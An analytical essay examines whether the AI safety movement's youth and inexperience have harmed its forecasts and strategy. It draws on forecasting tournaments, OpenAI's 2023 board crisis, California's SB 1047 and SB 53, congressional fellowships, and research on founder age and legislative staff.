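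A group's median also says little about its members, because individual errors can cancel out. Suppose one person forecast 20% on FrontierMath and another 60%. Each would have missed by about 20 points, but their average, 40%, would have missed by less than one. In general, if *m* is the average forecast and *θ* the outcome,

(*m* − *θ*)² = average squared error of individuals − average squared distance of individuals from *m*.

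The more people disagree, the better their average forecast looks compared with a typical member's. Much the same is true of the median. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. AI Digest's junior crowd may therefore have included many poor forecasters, as may any panel of professors.

The available individual results suggest that practice at forecasting helps. Epoch AI highlights Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests and came 14th out of 421, and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third. Results from two well-known people are weak evidence, since other experienced forecasters may have done badly without anyone mentioning it.

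Cotra reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. She forecast revenue of $110 billion for the end of 2026, compared with the superforecasters' $90 billion.

Todd's account suggests that feedback can improve forecasts within months rather than decades. He had guessed that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 rate, and he had misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2% to 4% should later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved, although he is judging his own progress.

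### Revenue and public opinion

Critics' best evidence is the forecast of public concern. AI Digest's forecasters expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about 50%. The forecasters with the highest estimates thought job losses and worries about AI safety would draw public attention. People who have worked on election campaigns know that answers to this question tend to be about the economy, immigration or the government, and that a subject can get heavy news coverage without displacing them.

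Even so, the forecasters could have done better without years in politics. Assuming no change would have given about 0.4%, which was much closer to the outcome than the 2% forecast and which a 22-year-old could have found in old polls. The size of the error also depends on which months are counted. The 0.6% outcome is an average over several months, whereas Cotra gives 1% for December 2025. No older group seems to have answered the same question, so we don't know whether wider experience would have helped.

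By contrast, the forecasters underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used an outdated number for OpenAI. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Forecasters who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas it grew almost fivefold. More experienced people also underestimated revenue the following year, including the superforecasters, who predicted $90 billion. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

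These forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about AI and underestimated how much customers would pay for it. A simple tendency to exaggerate AI's importance would have made both forecasts too high.

People in the community have noticed that they predict technology better than society. Nardo (2026), in the LessWrong post *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of Kokotajlo's technical predictions came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but most of his predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo argues that the community predicted technology well by expecting straight lines on logarithmic graphs to continue, and that this method either doesn't work for politics or gives the wrong answer. Politics, the economy and culture will increasingly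 determine what happens with AI, so the community's past success is becoming a poorer guide to its future accuracy.

This is the patchy expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe, so the community has good reason to consult people who have worked in politics about next year's polls or votes, where they have had plenty of feedback. Tetlock's results give less reason to expect those people to forecast the politics of 2040 better than others would.

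### From benchmarks to catastrophe

People who are right about next year's benchmarks are not necessarily right about the chance of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy in the 2022 tournament, on questions whose answers are now known, correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

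The expert panel's more recent forecasts help to explain why. In mid-2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, its members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For the period up to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. If we leave out the possibility of moderate progress, a person's overall estimate should be

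(chance of rapid progress × 10%) + (chance of slow progress × 2%).

Someone who raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should raise the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 8%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. A person who puts the risk at 50% must therefore disagree with the panel about what very capable AI would do or how well people would control it, and benchmark scores barely test either.

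A long career doesn't provide much of a test either. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year and another thinks it is 1%. The chance of going 30 years without a catastrophe would be 97% under the first estimate and 74% under the second. Thirty years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.3 to 1, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

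Smaller disasters would give forecasters feedback sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come after 2035 as before. Forecasters of any age may therefore have to wait years for their first chance to check a forecast of serious harm from AI.

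## Whether inexperience has led to poor strategy

The complaint that inexperienced people in AI safety make naive plans is easier to test than a forecast of catastrophe, because a plan to pass a law or remove a chief executive succeeds or fails within months or years. But people often call a plan naive just because it failed or because they dislike it, so the word needs a narrower meaning.

### What makes a plan naive

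In this section, a naive plan is one that fails for reasons an experienced practitioner would have foreseen from what people could have known at the time. The practitioner can be any age but must have done the same kind of work. For example, a lobbyist is the right judge of a plan to pass a bill, and a company director is the right judge of a boardroom fight.

Failure alone is weak evidence of naivety, because sensible plans often fail too. Suppose half of all plans are naive, and 90% of naive plans and 60% of sensible ones fail. Out of 100 plans, 45 naive ones and 30 sensible ones will fail, so a failed plan has a 60% chance of being naive, compared with 50% for plans in general. To learn much more, we have to look at why the plan failed.

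Disapproval of a campaign's outcome is no better a guide to whether its strategy was poor. Someone who thinks governments should leave AI alone will regret a successful campaign to regulate it because they disagree with its aim.

### What critics blame

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the movement had made, and inexperience was not among the main themes of their answers. Nine thought the movement relied too much on abstract arguments, eight thought it was too insular, and six thought it communicated badly with outsiders. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Only three said that the movement had underestimated what it could achieve through public opinion and legislation.

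The interviews can't rule out that inexperience has led to poor strategy, though. McLean chose interviewees partly for their seniority. Not every topic was discussed with everyone, so each count is a minimum. People in the movement also disagree about whether some of the supposed mistakes were mistakes. Four interviewees complained that some voices were too extreme, while Krueger thought the community was too scared of sensational language. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it.

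Critics of the neglect of politics attributed it to attitudes. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that people had persuaded themselves that the technical work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. The neglect may have been sensible at first. If the early members had little talent for politics, they might have done more harm by trying it.

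Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) also attributes the problem to insularity. For years, the community relied on long blog posts and private meetings with executives and policymakers, partly because it feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the community had a kind of "anti-politics" and would lose influence over legislation unless it found allies worried about jobs or surveillance. The commentator Anton Leicht replied that a broad movement might drop extinction risk in favour of more popular causes and damage the field's credibility. McCoy and Leicht both work on politics, so more political experience wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement.

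The article also shows that professional experience doesn't prevent blunders. John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades when the Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later, the center parted ways with him because of clips in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

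In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who warned about superintelligence convinced technology entrepreneurs that it was possible and enormously powerful, and so inspired them to build it. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety at a conference in 2015, and helped to found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond to the warnings in the same way, by developing AI for military use.

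He says this result was predictable and that he predicted it. In 2013 he asked two leading members of the rationalist community, one of them the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared. Both already knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the campaign's benefits would outweigh this risk. If his memory is accurate, they foresaw the danger and went ahead anyway. An experienced person might have done the same if the alternative was to warn nobody. We also don't know how much the warnings sped up AI companies' advances.

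Landau-Taylor blames the community's worldview for its poor strategy. He mentions its members' youth only once, and counts it in their favour, because organised groups of "young ideologues" who work for decades to gain power often succeed.

Most critics who blame inexperience are insiders. One doctoral student in the effective altruism community who worked on AI safety argued that companies in competitive markets would not keep paying for experience if it were useless, and that the movement should therefore stop giving important jobs to recent graduates who share its values. The student thought experienced managers would probably have prevented the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. Bankman-Fried was 30 when FTX collapsed in 2022, but experienced people also commit fraud. Bernard Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq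 stock exchange and was 70 when he was arrested for a larger fraud.

A better example is Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate with links to effective altruism who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. A political committee funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary, and he came second with about 18% of the vote. The student reports predicting that Flynn would do badly, based on how little experience his campaign's managers had. The definition requires this kind of foresight, although the student admits that the result may have had several causes. Experienced people can waste money on elections too. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent about $1 billion on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only American Samoa.

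The argument from competitive markets is reasonable for jobs that many organisations have had to fill, such as managing staff or keeping accounts. A non-profit with a loyal donor can hire badly for years because no competitor will put it out of business. But the argument doesn't extend to beliefs about AI. The student, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, made an exception for philosophical questions, on which outsiders and beginners might do better than conventional wisdom.

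### Policy fellows in Washington

In 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows worked through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

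The critics cited by Politico were worried about money and ideology. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the Horizon fellows would direct attention away from the harms AI was already doing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to people working on legislation that might affect their funder's interests. Neither complained that the fellows were too young. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risks, and a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides.

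Not all of the Horizon fellows were beginners. Open Philanthropy announced 15 people in the first class, including Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, who had been a programme officer at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Horizon now has a junior track, though. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) reports more than 100 fellows and alumni.

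Horizon's programme has succeeded in getting people into government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and many fellows receive permanent job offers. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows had a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

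Washington veterans were involved in the community's policy work, although a veteran would probably have expected news stories about a billionaire paying the salaries of congressional staff. Politico's clearest example of secrecy concerned Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher who had worked in the Biden White House. He said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff, and asked other recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

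### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI were, on average, about as old as he was. Altman was 38, Adam D'Angelo was 39, Ilya Sutskever was in his late thirties, Tasha McCauley was about 40 and Helen Toner was 31. Their careers varied more than their ages. According to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer and was running the question-and-answer website Quora. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* describes McCauley as a technology entrepreneur. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University,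 and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist.

The board had recently lost some of its most experienced members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in early 2023. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* also lists the departure of Will Hurd, a former congressman, that July. Sutskever testified, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. The departures therefore made it possible to remove Altman, but also left the board with fewer people who knew how to do it.

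Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the process of dismissing Altman was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in "board matters." At the other directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He took much of it from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and it didn't occur to him to check her accounts with the other people they described. He also hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

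Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told a jury in May 2026 that the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman was "amateur city". Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but nobody on the board had warned him, and he couldn't get clear reasons from them afterwards. He offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which meant the staff could follow them to Microsoft.

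Neither witness was neutral. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a commercial company. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But OpenAI's published summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale matched much of their account. The review found that the board had acted within its discretion, but had hurried and had not made a full inquiry, warned important stakeholders, or given Altman a chance to respond.

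The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Sutskever believed Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he found out. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She and McCauley both testified about the decision at the 2026 trial. According to Fortune (2026), Toner said Sutskever's approach to the board was a starting point for the dismissal. The directors may well have been right about Altman, but they needed to convince his staff. An experienced director who couldn't warn Microsoft in advance would at least have asked independent lawyers to interview witnesses and prepared an explanation for employees to read on the first day.

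The dismissal therefore fits the definition of a naive plan, but it is much weaker evidence about youth. D'Angelo, who had run a company for more than a decade, also voted for the dismissal, and was the only one of the four to keep his seat. A board of 60-year-old researchers who had never dismissed a chief executive could have made the same mistakes. Old and distinguished directors can also fail when their experience is in the wrong field. In 2014 the board of Theranos, a company that sold blood tests that didn't work, included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, who were both over 90.

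### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable precautions. A developer that failed to do so could have been liable if its model caused a catastrophe. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Three groups co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. One was Encode Justice (now Encode), which Sneha Revanur founded at 15 and which was still led by people in their teens and twenties. Another was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was also in his twenties. But the bill's author was Scott Wiener, a 54-year-old lawyer who had been a state senator for almost eight years. He knew far more about passing laws in California than most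 of the bill's critics.

The Guardian opinion article *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians* attributes the veto largely to lobbying. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him for a veto. On average, two thirds of each chamber had voted for the bill, and it did well in polls. Sympathetic groups had commissioned or conducted most of the polls, but 62% of Californians supported the bill in one designed with an opponent.

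Any experienced lobbyist would have expected the industry to fight the bill, but it was harder to foresee that the industry would win. Newsom vetoed only about one in six of the bills that reached him that year. A veto was more likely for a bill with such powerful opponents, but even a 50% chance of one wouldn't have made the attempt foolish, since legislators often bring back a bill in a different form.

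Wiener did so the following year. His next bill, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protected employees who raised concerns. It left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes. Encode co-sponsored it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

A shrewder campaign might have saved a year by starting with the weaker bill. Legislators and companies may also have accepted the weaker bill because they had seen the stronger one. California went through the process only once, so we can't tell which is right. Either way, the vetoed bill doesn't meet the definition of a naive plan, and an experienced politician led the attempt.

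Encode is also a reasonable example of young organisers who succeeded. Revanur told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she started the group in 2020 to oppose Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail in California with an algorithm's assessment of each defendant. She began with about 20 or 30 students, who telephoned voters and worked with local organisations. The measure lost by about 13 percentage points, but the students can't take most of the credit, because the bail industry also spent millions of dollars against it.

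Revanur's first concern about AI was racial bias, and her group didn't drop the subject when it later took up catastrophic risks. McLean's interviewees complained that many people in AI safety dismissed such concerns too quickly and so lost possible allies. Revanur's group of teenagers avoided this mistake, which many older people in the field had made.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry had a large financial advantage. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had raised more than $75 million, and that the network put the figure at $140 million. Its leaders were Zac Moffatt, who had run the digital side of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer.

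People who wanted stricter rules for AI had experienced leaders too. Two former members of Congress founded Public First, the best-known network on that side. They were Brad Carson, a Democrat who was 59 at the time of the election, and Chris Stewart, a Republican who was 66. Anthropic gave the network $20 million. Public First's experienced leadership contrasts sharply with the Flynn campaign, although it is a separate organisation with its own donors.

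Counting winners is a poor way to judge either side's plan, because a group can look successful without having changed anything. Suppose a group supports 30 candidates, of whom 24 are in safe seats with a 95% chance of winning and 6 are in close races with a 50% chance. It should expect about 26 winners, a success rate of 86%, even if its money makes no difference. It would be fairer to count only the close races, where about 3 of the 6 candidates should win without the group's help.

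Even that test would show little about whether inexperience led to poor strategy, because people with long careers in politics led both networks.

### Age and experience in companies and legislatures

A few cases can't show how much experience usually helps. The largest relevant body of evidence is about people who start companies. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda, 2020) used American government records on 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 and hired at least one employee. The founders' average age was about 42, and it was 45 among founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies.

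A 50-year-old founder was about 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to reach that top group. But the absolute difference is tiny. If a 30-year-old's chance were 7 in 10,000, a 50-year-old's would be about 13 in 10,000. The study also found that people who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry were 85% more likely to succeed than those with no experience in it.

That second result is more useful for AI safety because it suggests that a 29-year-old who has worked in Congress for five years may be better prepared to run a lobbying group than a 50-year-old engineer. But experience may teach less in politics, where feedback is rarer than in business. People who start a company at 50 may also have more savings and better contacts than those who start at 30, or may take the risk only when they have an unusually good idea.

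Research on Congress also provides some evidence that experience helps. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman, 2020) found that House members with more experienced legislative staff tended to get further with their bills. Experienced staff may help bills advance, but they may also prefer to work for members who are already effective.

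Even senior congressional staff can be badly wrong about the public. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of 101 senior staff, who often misjudged their constituents' views on subjects such as gun control and climate change. They had worked in politics for years, but an office hears mostly from people who write, call or visit, and few of those people are typical voters. AI Digest's forecasters, who had much less political experience, made a similar mistake when they expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

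### What young people can do that others can't

Defenders of the community's young staff can point out that Congress also depends on young aides, but those aides usually have a chief of staff who can warn them against offending a committee chair. A young director of a small non-profit may have no such adviser, especially in AI safety, which has difficulty hiring senior people. It is therefore more useful to compare whole teams than individuals. Encode's work with Wiener, for example, brought together young and experienced people.

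Young people can also take risks that would end an older person's career. The best evidence comes from 1960, when black college students across the American South sat down at lunch counters that refused to serve them. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) studied 334 cities and found that sit-ins greatly increased the chance that a city's lunch counters would desegregate, even after allowing for local conditions that made both protest and desegregation more likely.

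Older civil rights leaders had relied more on lawsuits, and some were wary of the sit-ins. A student could spend a night in jail without losing a house or a teaching job. But the students had help from experienced organisers. Ella Baker, who was 56, called the meeting that turned the local protests into a national organisation. James Lawson, who was 31 and had studied non-violence in India, trained the students in Nashville.

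The comparison with AI safety is limited, because the students were protesting against a visible injustice and their protests lost shops money. Young people also aren't the only ones free to take risks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at 75 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Mid-career people with children and mortgages may have the most to lose.

Finally, experienced advisers may rely on habits they learned from slower technologies. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as choosing job applicants. This is a sensible way to regulate most products, but it suits a chatbot badly, because people can use the same model for almost anything. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute,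 an AI safety group, had asked for the law to cover such models.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, was a physics professor in his fifties, so this was a success for people who knew the technology, whatever their age. They still needed experienced legislators to turn the request into law.
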